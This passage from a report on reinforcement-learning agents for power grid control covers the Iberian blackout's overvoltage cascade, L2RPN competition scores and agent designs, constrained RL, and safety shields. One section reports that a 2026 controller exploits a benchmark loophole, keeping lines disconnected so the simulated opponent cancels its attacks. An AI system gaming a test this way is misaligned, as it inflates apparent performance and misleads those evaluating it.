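| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France disconnect |

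Just before the Granada disconnection, the voltage on the 400 kV grid there was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit used in most of Europe. Some relays measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the transmission grid's voltage is acceptable.

Spanish rules also left very little margin. They allowed the grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants' relays were set below the required level, and some disconnected their plant without the delay that would have let a short voltage spike pass.

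At 12:32, operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and reconnecting them by hand took time. Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and only automatic voltage control could have limited the rise. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed mainly for a shortage of generation and could not stop the cascade.

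The wind and solar plants contributed to the blackout through how they controlled reactive power, and several large conventional generators provided less voltage support than the rules required. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* rejects some commentators' claims that the cause was renewable energy itself or a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. The panel's simulations support UKERC's conclusion about inertia, because they show that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more of it.

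### What line loadings do not show

L2RPN's focus on overloads makes sense, since many large blackouts have started with them. But three weeks after the Iberian blackout, overvoltage caused another one in North Macedonia, on 18 May 2025. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the transmission system there had been operating above its 420 kV limit, and that every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV grids had disconnected.

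Actions that relieve an overload can make an overvoltage worse. In Italy, operators needed to stop the pumps and reconnect the Lukmanier line. In Spain, reconnecting lines raised the voltage before the cascade, and the automatic disconnection of pumps tended to raise it further during the collapse. An agent rewarded for keeping line loadings low learns to act as the Italian case required. It cannot learn about the danger in the Spanish case, because the simulator controls the voltage. Kelly and colleagues explain that the organisers left voltage control out to avoid making the problem too complex, and that they might add it later.

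Adding N-1 security to the benchmark would not be enough either. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the TSOs' calculations showed that the Iberian grid was N-1 secure throughout that morning. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish TSO, argued that a series of events went far beyond what the N-1 criterion covers. The company had an obvious interest in this explanation, but several things did go wrong within a short time.

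Albustami and Taha point to a weakness in the standard check. It calculates the flows and voltages at which the grid would settle after a failure, but leaves out the relay settings inside power plants. The Granada disconnection was a single event, but the check could easily have missed the disconnections that followed 19 seconds later.

Grid2Op also calculates only settled states. The whole Iberian collapse, from the rapid voltage rise at 12:32:00 to the loss of the last link to France 84 seconds later, would fit within one of its five-minute steps. A power flow solver might find a settled state that looks acceptable but that a real grid would never reach, because relays would disconnect generators first.

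Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that MARL2GRID-TR leaves out fast transients and the detailed behaviour of protective equipment and inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Even the Italian blackout could be only partly reproduced, because Grid2Op could represent the 24 minutes before the San Bernardino line failed but not the loss of synchronism and fast voltage drop in the 12 seconds afterwards.

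An agent that acts every five minutes could not have stopped either blackout in its last seconds. That requires automatic equipment, and the Iberian panel recommended generators that respond to voltage and automatic control of shunt reactors. An agent might have helped in the half hour beforehand, about six time steps, if it could estimate how each line reconnection would affect the voltage.

Albustami and Taha developed a check that could support such decisions. For each possible event, including switching a line, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the time the relay takes to act, and predicts which plants will disconnect next. In simulations on four standard grids and a 2,000-bus model that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, no plant that the check classed as safe disconnected within the time its relay takes to act.

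The check needs data on relay settings and voltages inside power plants, and it flags any plant with insufficient data. The data requirement would be a serious problem in Spain, where grid companies had almost no data on small rooftop solar systems, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

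## How well have competition agents run the simulated network?

The organisers' most detailed published results are for the second competition of 2020, which they ran for the NeurIPS conference. The Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06 out of 100. These scores are harder to interpret than exam marks.

### The 2020 score

The organisers tested each agent on 24 separate weeks of grid operation that they had kept secret, two from each month of the year. They calculated the operating cost of each week and converted it to a score on a scale with four fixed points.

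| Score | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| −100 | The grid blacks out immediately |
| 0 | The agent does as well as one that never acts |
| 80 | The agent keeps the grid running to the end of the week |
| 100 | The agent also keeps operating costs as low as the scale can register |

The last 20 points were mainly for reducing the energy lost on the lines. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, no agent earned any of them, so the practical maximum was 80.

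The zero point varies from week to week because the do-nothing agent lasts longer in some weeks than in others. Suppose it lasts until Tuesday in one week and Friday in another. An agent that lasts until Thursday in both earns a positive score in the first week and a negative one in the second. The organisers found the scale too harsh near zero, where a difference of a few time steps could lower an agent's score by up to 20 points.

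An average score of 59 is therefore not the percentage of weeks the agent finished, or of time it kept the grid in service. The published results allow a rough estimate of how the winner earned its points. All the leading agents lost the grid in nine of the 24 weeks, so the winner finished at most 15. Those 15 weeks were worth at most 1,200 points, while an average of 59.26 requires 1,422. The winner must have earned at least 222 points in weeks that ended in a blackout, an average of at least 25 or so across the nine. In those weeks it usually did better than doing nothing would have.

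Agents with very different records can have the same average score. An agent scores 60 if it finishes 18 weeks and only matches the do-nothing agent in the other six. Another could score about the same by getting most of the way through every week without finishing any.

The score also can't be converted into a blackout rate for a real grid, because the organisers chose test weeks that covered a range of problems and set the line limits themselves. Marot (2022), one of the organisers at RTE, says they calibrated the limits so that congestion would appear a few percent of the time. The score is more useful for comparing agents. An agent that finishes a week in which it would otherwise have scored 0 raises its average by 80/24, or 3.3 points.

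### Results on the two tracks

In the robustness track, agents ran the 36-substation grid against the opponent, which disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The adaptability track used the 118-substation grid and tested whether agents could cope with a changing energy mix. Teams could train on five mixes, with 10% to 30% renewables, but did not know which mixes the test would use.

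| Place | Robustness | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu, 59.26 | Baidu, 51.06 |
| 2 | Huawei, 46.89 | Huawei, 49.32 (no learning) |
| 3 | State Grid of China, 44.62 | State Grid of China, 49.26 |
| 4 | Geirina, 43.16 | Geirina, 42.70 |
| 5 | tlEEmCES, 41.38 (no learning) | TonyS, 28.02 |

The organisers' own rule-based agent scored about 25. Around 15 participants beat that score on the robustness track, and about half as many did on the adaptability track. Baidu and Huawei had no background in the power sector.

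The organisers write that almost all of the nine unfinished weeks on the robustness track fell in winter, when consumption is highest, though their list also includes a week in April and one in October. They judged that topology actions alone might have been enough to finish four of the weeks, and that three more would have required redispatch as well. The last two looked nearly impossible to finish without remedies the competition did not offer, such as voltage control or disconnecting some customers.

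On the adaptability track, no agent finished seven of the weeks, all from the two mixes with the most renewable energy (27% and 32%). The 32% mix was slightly outside the range that teams had trained on. Three of the seven weeks began with so many overloads that the organisers considered them infeasible. In the other four, the main difficulty was carrying a large amount of renewable power away from one substation. Each week with 17% or 22% renewables was finished by at least one agent. TSOs expect conditions like those in the high-renewable weeks to become more common.

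### How the top three agents worked

Every leading team first discarded nearly all of the more than 70,000 discrete actions. Baidu kept 1,000 and Huawei about 200. The teams also relied on simple rules, such as doing nothing while every line is well below its limit, reconnecting lines as soon as the game allows it, and returning to the original layout when possible. When the grid was in trouble, the learned policy chose among the remaining actions, and the agent simulated the policy's best proposals before acting on one.

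Huawei built its robustness agent in four stages, which van der Sar and colleagues describe in their survey.

1. A "teacher" tried out the full set of actions in simulation and kept the 208 that proved most useful.
2. A "tutor" ran the grid by simulating these 208 actions and taking the best one each time. It scored between 40 and 45.
3. A "junior", which was a neural network, learned to imitate the tutor's choices. It scored about 40.
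4. A "senior" started from the junior's network and improved it through RL, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. It scored close to 50 during development and 46.89 in the final test.

Imitation gives the neural network a reasonable starting point, so it doesn't begin with random switching that blacks out the grid almost at once. But the tutor evaluates actions only one step ahead, and a neural network that copies it has the same weakness. Reinforcement learning can then reward actions whose benefits come later.

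Baidu's policy was a neural network with a few million parameters. It gave each of the 1,000 actions a probability, and the agent simulated the most probable ones and took the one that left the line loadings safest. Selecting actions by simulation makes training difficult. Most RL algorithms estimate how a small change to each parameter would affect the reward, but here a small change often has no effect because the agent still selects the same action. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, give this selection step as the reason for training such an agent with black-box optimisation, which needs only the final result of each run.

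Baidu used an evolutionary method of this kind. Such methods generally make many copies of the neural network with small random changes, run them all in the simulator, and shift the parameters towards the copies that did best. The reward was how long the agent survived. Baidu had been stuck at around 45 points, like the other leading teams, until it introduced this training ten days before the deadline. The training took 30 minutes on 500 processor cores.

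State Grid's agent learned to estimate the total future reward of each action and favoured the actions with the highest estimates. It closely followed the design Geirina won with in 2019.

The three agents also behaved differently. Over all the test weeks, Baidu's agent rearranged substations 299 times, State Grid's 296 times and Huawei's 173 times. More than 70% of the time, each agent rearranged one substation and then went back to doing nothing. The most changes in a row were 15 for State Grid's agent, six for Baidu's and five for Huawei's. The organisers thought operators might prefer the behaviour of Baidu's agent, which used a moderate number of substations and sequences of medium length.

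### What learning added

Huawei's stages give the most direct comparison of agents with and without learning, because the tutor and the senior used the same 208 actions. The tutor, which did not learn, scored between 40 and 45, while the senior scored between 46.89 and about 50, depending on the test weeks. Learning therefore added roughly 2 to 10 points. An agent would gain 10 points by finishing three weeks in which it had previously scored 0. Baidu's evolutionary training also added about 10 points, but over an earlier learned agent.

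Learned agents had a larger lead over agents without learning on the robustness track than on the adaptability track. On the robustness track, the best agent without learning came fifth, 18 points behind Baidu. On the adaptability track, Huawei entered a rule-based agent that simulated an ordered list of 200 topology actions. It came second, just ahead of State Grid's learned agent and 1.74 points behind Baidu, a gap equivalent to about half a finished week. The organisers concluded that Huawei's result limits how much value machine learning can have added.

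The gap on the adaptability track might have been larger if teams had spent more time on it. Some spent about two months on one track and only two or three weeks on the other. Baidu's late breakthrough came on the robustness track, and no team made a comparable improvement on the adaptability track. Still, a short list of good actions and a simulator were enough to get within two points of the best learned agent, and the learned agents also relied on both.

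### The "super-human" sequence

The "super-human performance demonstration" mentioned in the organisers' summary of the competition refers to one morning on the robustness track. At 6 am on a simulated 11 December, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line that supplied much of the consumption in one corner of the grid. The power moved to smaller lines and overloaded some of them, while demand kept rising until 10 am. Only Baidu's agent kept the grid running. It took 20 actions at seven substations over four hours, including some sequences of three to five actions.

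No human operator attempted the same task. The organisers called some of the action sequences super-human because people find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. Operators may well struggle to find such sequences, but they might still have kept the grid running with a shorter solution, or a less elegant one that worked just as well.

Baidu's agent then lost the grid after a later attack that, according to the organisers, "a human could most probably have solved". Nobody tested this judgement either, and it seems to conflict with the same analysis's listing of this week as one of the two that looked nearly impossible. The two claims could both be true if the human had remedies that the agent lacked. The episode does show that the agent found a long switching sequence that the other leading agents missed. The organisers concluded that such an agent would be better as an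 assistant than in full charge of the grid.

### Results from other editions

Geirina and Learning_RL took the first two places in 2019, on the 14-substation grid, and the contest among the top five was tight, according to L2RPN's results page. Geirina's agent already had most of the features of the 2020 agents. It learned by imitation and then by RL, acted only when a line passed a warning level, and simulated its best proposals. Learning_RL trained its agent, the one that acted without simulation, on easier tasks before harder ones.

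A team called Kaist won the first competition of 2020, which used the 36-substation grid without an opponent. Its agent learned to estimate the value of the layout an action would produce, rather than the value of each of some 65,000 actions, so its neural network needed a much smaller output. The same approach did not do well in the NeurIPS competition later that year, though the team did not participate very actively.

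Agents without learning remained competitive. In 2021, when the ranking also depended on alarms, the runner-up simulated Huawei's 208 actions and took the best one. In 2022, on the 118-substation grid with its future energy mix, the second- and third-placed agents did not use learning. The runner-up searched 314 topology actions by brute force and used an optimiser for redispatch. Its designers had also tried RL but could not get better results. The third-placed agent had a list of 1,000 randomly selected actions, each combining line switching with redispatch, and took the one that most reduced the highest line loading.

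The 2022 winner did use learning. It used AlphaZero, a method best known from board games, in which a neural network guided the agent's search through possible action sequences in the simulator towards promising ones. The agent could therefore look several moves ahead, unlike the tutor in Huawei's design. It chose from 2,000 topology actions. If none cleared the congestion, it tried redispatch, and if that failed, it tried redispatch combined with each of the five best topology actions.

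Researchers have continued to use the 2022 environment. Twelve teams took part in the 2023 Delft competition, and a team from the University of California, Santa Cruz won with a score of 58.98, according to TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023). The runner-up has two listed scores, 54.44 and 52.01. Chauhan and Baranwal, who had developed PowRL, came third with 42.44.

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compares several agents on this environment, using 20 random seeds. A greedy agent scored 37.91 on average and an RL agent 37.13. Both scores varied by about four points from seed to seed, so the difference is too small to rank them. A stronger agent averaged 41.81, and its median run lasted 1,263 of the week's 2,016 steps.

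### The Artelys agent

The Île-de-France competition of 2023 used an energy mix based on projections for France in 2035. An agent could act independently in each of the grid's three zones, which multiplied the number of possible combinations of actions. Artelys came first on the final leaderboard with an agent that combines RL, optimisation and expert rules, and works through several steps when a problem arises.

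1. A simple test, such as a threshold on the highest line loading, determines whether the grid needs an intervention at all.
2. A learned policy proposes topology actions.
3. If these are not enough, an optimiser looks for changes in redispatch and curtailment that relieve the overloaded lines at low cost and with low carbon emissions. It first tries the grid's current layout. If that fails, it tries the best layouts that the learned policy proposed.
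4. The agent checks whether it can also undo some of its earlier changes. One zone may need a remedy while another is ready to return to its original layout.
5. It simulates the resulting action before carrying it out.

When the grid is back to normal, the agent restores the original layout, cancels its redispatch and reconnects lines. The learned policy handles only topology, and the optimiser handles the continuous quantities.

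Artelys trained the policy much as Huawei had in 2020. It selected useful actions by simulation, recorded the choices of a greedy agent, trained a neural network to imitate them and then improved it with PPO. The white paper credits earlier work by Lehna and colleagues, whose *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) analyses Huawei's agent and develops better versions of it, with and without RL.

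The competition's total score combined scores for operation, use of renewable energy, and the agent's alerts. Artelys published the top three teams' results. The totals fit weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewable energy and 25% for alerts, which makes it possible to calculate what each team would have scored without the alerts.

| Team | Total | Operational | Renewable | Alerts | Total without alerts |
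|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 66.24 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 69.16 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 65.58 |

Artelys won because of its alerts. The second team's agent ran the grid slightly better and wasted much less renewable energy.

La Javaness, another French company, came third by leaderboard score, and its agent finished 140 of the 208 test weeks (67%). Some accounts, however, name it as the winner. Van der Sar and colleagues put it first and Artelys second, but they treat the two competitions of 2023 as one. The title of a page about a successor to La Javaness's agent, *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, also describes the company's result as a victory.

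### The best scores in 2026

On the smallest grid, agents now almost always succeed. *Learning to Run Power Networks* describes an AlphaZero-style agent that survived an average of 98.43% of a four-week episode on the 14-substation grid, against 91.80% for a heavily tuned version of PPO and 10.5% for doing nothing. The two agents' scores are averages of the best results from four training runs, so a single trained agent may do a little worse. The simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid survived, worked best. The study still concludes that pure RL is not sufficient, because the agent also depends on hand-written rules.

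Larger grids remain harder, especially for agents that can only use topology actions. Dogoulis and Cordy tested a new method in which a neural network predicts the risk of each action and a learned policy chooses among the 512 with the lowest predicted risk. On the 36-substation grid, without an opponent, their agent lasted an average of 1,774 of the week's 2,017 steps, or 88%. On the 118-substation grid from the 2023 competition, it lasted only 435 steps, about a day and a half. A version of La Javaness's agent restricted to topology actions lasted 718 steps, or two and a half days. Dogoulis and Cordy used only five test weeks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both agents fell far short of a full week.

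The most recent competition results come from the AI4REALNET challenge of 2026, which used a modified version of the 2023 environment. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that finished 189 of the 208 final test weeks, or 91%. The controller contains no learned policy. When the grid is congested, it collects promising actions from a library of 907 substation layouts, a search for other switching options, and two optimisers. It then simulates each candidate over the next ten minutes and takes the best action or combination of actions. It decided in less than 0.77 seconds in 99% of cases.

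This controller scored 64.39 in the final test. It had scored 72.93 in an earlier validation phase, but the team had used that phase to choose among 14 versions, so the final score is a fairer measure. The controller was one of the top five entries, and another entry may have scored higher.

The number of weeks an agent finishes is a better guide to its reliability than its score. The 2026 score uses the same weights as the last column of the 2023 table, where the best result was 69.16. The controller scored about a point less than La Javaness's agent did in 2023, although it finished 49 more weeks. Part of the reason may be that the score also includes the cost of redispatch, so an agent can finish a week and earn fewer than 80 points. The test weeks also differ. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not worked out why their own score fell between the two phases even though the controller finished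 more weeks.

Some of the controller's success comes from a loophole in the benchmark. The opponent has a list of lines it can attack in each zone, and it cancels an attack if any line on the list is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each zone whenever loadings allow. In the team's own 764 test weeks, the controller faced only 62 attacks. When the team removed the part that disconnects these lines, it faced 2,378. On a real grid, disconnecting a line does not stop lightning from striking another one, and it reduces spare capacity. But the controller finished 706 of the 764 weeks with this trick and 679 without it, so the loophole explains only a small part of the result.

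The same tests show how much the controller depends on combining its methods. Without one of its optimisers, it finished 631 weeks instead of 706. That optimiser on its own finished only 70, fewer than the 152 finished by an agent that did nothing. Most of the optimiser's failures came from requesting changes from generators that they could not physically make. The full controller uses a simulation check to filter out such requests.

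Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learning in three places. A learned component that suggested extra actions brought no measurable improvement, and a learned method for ranking actions only matched the hand-written one. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They also trained models to predict which actions would help the grid survive a line failure several hours later. Given one action that would help and one that would not, the best model would pick the right one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team notes that these results apply only to the models it tested, and that a learned component might still find useful actions outside the controller's library.

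## Can safe behaviour be learned, or must it be enforced?

Most successful competition agents simulate their proposals before acting, so their results don't show how safely the learned policy would run the grid by itself. The RL2Grid and MARL2GRID-TR benchmarks test standard learning algorithms without that check. With topology actions, the algorithms can run a small grid but not a large one, and training them with explicit safety limits has so far made the results worse.

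### Learning from the reward alone

RL2Grid has 39 tasks on seven Grid2Op grids. The agent uses topology actions in 32 of the tasks and redispatch and curtailment in the other seven. To shorten the list of topology actions, Marchesini and colleagues spent 72 hours simulating randomly sampled actions and ranked them by how long the grid stayed in operation. The easiest version of each topology task offers only the 50 highest-ranked actions.

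For topology actions, the reward gives survival a weight of 0.1, and line loading and operating cost 0.3 each. Safety is therefore only one part of the reward, and an agent can accept an overload if it gains more from the other parts.

The table gives the average survival rates of agents trained with PPO on the easiest version of four tasks. The "95% rule" lets the policy act only when at least one line is loaded above 95%.

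| Grid | PPO alone | With the 95% rule | With the 95% rule and a return to the original layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance, opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, opponent, batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

An episode lasts a month, so a rate of 0.04 means the grid stayed up for about 27 hours and a rate of 0.18 means about five days.

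The 95% rule helped some other algorithms even more. DQN, which learns to estimate the total future reward of each action, went from 0.07 to 0.86 on the 14-substation grid. The rule is a simple form of enforcement. It only stops the policy from rearranging a grid that has no problem, and gives no guidance on how to relieve an overload.

Each training run had a limit of 48 hours on ordinary processors. The added rules take extra computing, so agents with them completed far fewer training steps in that time, but they usually still did better than agents without them. Longer training might raise all the figures. But Dogoulis and Cordy, who trained PPO separately, also found that it lasted only 113 of the 2,017 steps in a week on a 118-substation grid.

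### Safety as a constraint

A constrained MDP has one or more cost functions in addition to the reward, and a limit on the expected total of each cost over an episode. The agent has to collect as much reward as possible without exceeding the limits. RL2Grid defines two costs. One covers load shedding, which means leaving some demand unserved, and islanding. At each time step t it is

C(t) = L(t) + I(t)

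where L(t) is 1 if generation falls short of demand, and I(t) is 1 if part of the grid has become an electrical island. The total has to be zero. Either event ends the episode, so this amounts to requiring that the agent never lose the grid.

The other cost covers overloads:

C(t) = Σ [O(ℓ, t) + D(ℓ, t)]

The sum runs over all lines ℓ. O is 1 while a line is above its thermal limit, and D is 1 if the simulator has disconnected the line because of an overload. The total over the episode must stay below a threshold τ. If τ is 50, a single line can be overloaded for just over four hours in a month. A loading of 1.01 counts as much as one of 1.5.

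These limits apply to the average over many episodes, so even a successfully trained agent could occasionally have a disastrous month. For example, an agent with no overloads in 99 episodes and a cost of 4,900 in the hundredth averages 49, which satisfies a limit of 50.

Most algorithms can't handle such limits directly, so they turn them into a penalty. With one cost, they maximise

J_R − λ(J_C − τ)

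where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets the price of exceeding the limit. Suppose τ is 50, the agent's episodes cost 80 on average, and λ is 0.1. The penalty is then 3 points. The algorithm raises λ for as long as the cost stays above the limit, and by the time λ reaches 1, the same policy loses 30 points. Once the cost drops below the limit, λ falls towards zero and the agent can concentrate on the reward. With an ordinary reward, the designer has to guess the right price for an overload. The Lagrangian method adjusts the price during training.

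### Why constrained agents did worse

Marchesini and colleagues tried this on RL2Grid's 14-substation grid, which ordinary PPO handled fairly well. Constrained PPO failed to control the grid effectively and often exceeded its limits. It caused more severe overloads than agents trained without a constraint.

MARL2GRID-TR provides survival rates for a similar comparison. It assigns one agent to each zone of the grid, with three agents on the 14-substation grid. Marchesini and colleagues trained these agents with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. Each agent has its own policy, but during training they share an estimate of future reward based on the whole grid. The benchmark also includes a single PPO agent that sees the whole grid. The trained agents were tested on two years of data.

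| Algorithm | No constraint | Load shedding and islanding constraint | Overload constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, three agents | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| PPO, one agent | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An agent that did nothing had a survival rate of 0.18, so only one of the four constrained versions beat it, and only just.

RL2Grid only hypothesises that the more severe overloads occur because constrained agents have difficulty learning to run the grid at all. This is plausible because a penalty discourages overloads but doesn't make it any easier to find the few actions that relieve them, and an agent that hasn't found those actions will keep causing overloads.

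The form of the costs suggests further reasons. The cost for load shedding and islanding arrives only when the episode ends, so it doesn't indicate which earlier action was responsible. And if an agent can't find any policy that stays within the limit, λ keeps growing. The penalty can then outweigh the reward, including the line-loading term that indicates which actions help.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, make a related argument about hard limits. The algorithm learns only whether an action breaks a limit, not which direction would be an improvement. They expect agents to become overcautious and settle early on a poor policy. The best constrained agents in MARL2GRID-TR fit this description, as they tended to settle on a single topology change that freed some line capacity, and the grid then stayed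 up for about a fifth of the month.

Another weakness of the overload cost is that an agent that loses the grid early has little time to accumulate overloads. In MARL2GRID-TR, the single agent with the overload constraint kept the grid in operation for only 1% of the month, or about seven hours. Marchesini and colleagues call the constraint satisfaction promising, but a low overload count over so short a time is weak evidence of safety.

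Some of RL2Grid's settings may also have contributed. Its main text sets the load shedding threshold at zero, but its appendix gives zero for overloads and 50 for load shedding. If the appendix is right, the agent had to go a month without a single overload. The discount factor was also low, at 0.9, so an outcome an hour (12 steps) ahead counted 28% as much as an immediate one. But these settings don't explain the general pattern, because MARL2GRID-TR's constrained agents also did badly with thresholds of zero for load shedding and 50 for overloads, and a discount factor of 0.99.

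Zhang and colleagues replaced the hard limits with a smoother measure, based on the share of lines that are overloaded and the share of junctions whose voltage is out of range. A neural network called a safety critic predicts the future total of this measure, and training penalises the policy if the prediction is too high. Adding this to ACE, an existing learning algorithm, gave mixed results. On a 118-substation grid, average survival rose from 190 to 271 steps, and the share of time with an overload fell from 0.85% to 0.49%. On a 36-substation grid, average survival rose from 619 to 684 steps, but the share of time with an overload also rose, from 1.38% to 1.50%, and voltage violations rose from 2.5% to 3.7%.

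The penalty may not have caused any of these changes. By Zhang and colleagues' description, it applies only when the predicted cost exceeds 1, but the safety critic, which makes that prediction, always outputs a value between 0 and 1. Unless their code differs from the description, the penalty is always zero. The safety critic could still affect the policy indirectly, because the two share some layers of the neural network.

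### Large grids and easier actions

With eleven agents and topology actions, MAPPO rarely kept the 118-substation grid running for more than a few steps, even without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues give four explanations.

- Useful sequences of actions are extremely rare among so many possibilities. One of the eleven agents has 65,706 actions to choose from.
- An action that relieves the lines in one zone often overloads lines far away.
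- Each agent sees only part of the grid, and the penalty for an overload arrives late and is the same for everyone. An agent can't easily tell whether its own action was the cause.
- Early random actions have lasting consequences, such as waiting times and forced disconnections, and often leave the grid in a state from which it can't recover.

Poor coordination between agents can't be the whole explanation, because RL2Grid's single agent, which saw the entire grid, also did badly with 118 substations. The number of actions and their lasting consequences affect a single agent as much as they affect a group of eleven.

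The multi-agent results also show that a helpful rule can become harmful. When the agents on the 14-substation grid could act only when loading exceeded 90%, survival fell to about 20%. The researchers attribute this to the agents having too few opportunities to practise actions that need several zones to cooperate.

Agents learned better with redispatch and curtailment. On the 118-substation grid, PPO had a survival rate of 0.67 and MAPPO 0.58, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing and 0.34 for a simple program that reconnects lines. The agent sets only 69 continuous quantities, and a small change to one of them usually has a small effect, so it can improve gradually. MAPPO was still ahead after three million training steps, and PPO needed about ten million to reach 0.67.

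Redispatch isn't always easier to learn, though. On RL2Grid's 14-substation grid, PPO reached only 0.17 with redispatch, compared with 0.74 with 50 topology actions. On the hardest 118-substation grid, it reached 0.25. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.67 in MARL2GRID-TR, because RL2Grid measures survival over a month, while MARL2GRID-TR uses week-long episodes on its 118-substation grid. The 0.25 corresponds to about seven days of survival, and the 0.67 to less than five. The benchmarks also used different rewards and test data, so it's safer to compare each agent with the do-nothing agent in the same benchmark.

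The constrained results in both benchmarks cover only topology actions on the 14-substation grid, so constrained training might do better on other tasks. Researchers could test this on the *PowerZooJax* benchmark (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In its transmission task, the agent decides which of 54 generators to run and how much each should produce. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, and line overloads and reserve capacity shortfalls are two separate safety costs. An episode has only 48 half-hour steps, the agent doesn't switch lines or rearrange substations, and the simulator handles much of the physics by solving an optimal power flow at every step.

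### Limits that training cannot change

The alternative is to put the limits in fixed code that applies whatever the policy has learned. One way is to remove unsuitable actions before training begins. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023), working with TenneT, used fixed rules to cut the possible substation layouts on a 14-substation grid from 248 to 112. They then dropped substations with only one remaining layout and added an explicit "do nothing" action, which left 106 actions.

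Their agent also uses a mask, which can exclude actions during operation. After the policy chooses a substation, the mask adds a large negative number to the score of every layout for the other substations, so the probability of choosing one of those is practically zero. Dogoulis and Cordy use a mask to exclude actions that the rules don't allow at that moment, for example because a waiting time hasn't ended.

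A shorter list of actions also makes learning easier. PPO survived 74% of the month on RL2Grid's 14-substation grid with 50 preselected actions, but only 38% on the same grid in MARL2GRID-TR, where the agents have about 200 actions between them. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the length of the list may not explain the whole gap.

But a list drawn up in advance can't show whether an action is safe now. In the earlier example, splitting the substation is safe when each plant produces 150 MW, but causes an overload when one of them is a wind farm producing 200 MW. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to calculate the flows for the current situation.

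Simulating every action before choosing one gives good results but takes time. Dogoulis and Cordy compared PPO with a greedy agent that works this way. On the 14-substation grid, the greedy agent finished every test week, while PPO lasted an average of 1,679 of 2,017 steps. On the 36-substation grid, which has 66,978 actions, the greedy agent earned 32% more reward than PPO but took an average of 184 milliseconds per step, compared with 4 for PPO.

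Their own agent, whose neural network predicts the highest line loading instead of simulating every action, needed only 0.9 milliseconds on that grid and earned 95% of the greedy agent's reward. It gives each action a weight proportional to

exp(−predicted loading / T)

where T is a constant. If T is 0.1, an action with a predicted loading of 0.9 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a predicted loading of 1.0. The agent combines these weights with the preferences of its learned policy. This steers it towards safer actions, but it isn't a check. If the neural network underestimates the loading, nothing stops the agent from taking a dangerous action, unless a simulation follows.

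### A safety shield in Grid2Op

A safety shield is a fixed check, outside the learned policy, that predicts whether an action will break a limit and blocks it if so. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) presents one built for Grid2Op.

1. The learned policy proposes an action, which is either to do nothing or to disconnect one line.
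2. The shield simulates the action one step ahead and finds the highest line loading.
3. If that loading is within the shield's limit, the agent carries out the action.
4. If not, the shield blocks the action and substitutes another one.

Malik describes the last two steps differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the limit is typically 1.0, and the shield looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. In the appendix, which contains the implementation details, the limit is 0.98, and the shield replaces the proposed action with doing nothing.

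The clearest test used the 14-substation grid with a forced line outage. Malik ran 20 episodes, each lasting 200 steps (almost 17 hours), and reported averages.

| Agent | Steps survived | Highest loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

In the two-level version, the learned policy proposes a goal for the grid's layout and a separate layer carries it out.

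The shield more than tripled the survival of the ordinary policy. The average highest loading was still 1.14, even though the shield rejects any action that would take a line above its limit. This is partly because the outage itself can overload a line before the agent acts, and there may then be no good action left. In the two-line example, the first line has a loading of 1.11. Disconnecting the second line would make things worse, so the shield blocks that and does nothing, and the first line stays overloaded until it disconnects. Splitting the substation would solve the problem, but the policy can't propose it.

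A shield therefore depends on something else to find a remedy. In Malik's test, the two-level policy did this so well that the shield blocked an action only once every four episodes. Most of the improvement from 158 to 200 steps probably came from the policy, but it's hard to be sure because the test didn't include the two-level policy without a shield.

Malik then moved the agents to a larger grid, with 59 lines, without retraining them. The version with two levels and a shield survived all 200 steps, with an average highest loading of 0.87. The ordinary policy with no shield did too, with 0.88, so the test was too easy to show whether the shield helps on a larger grid. The episodes were also short compared with the 2,016 steps of a competition week.

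### When the forecast or the model is wrong

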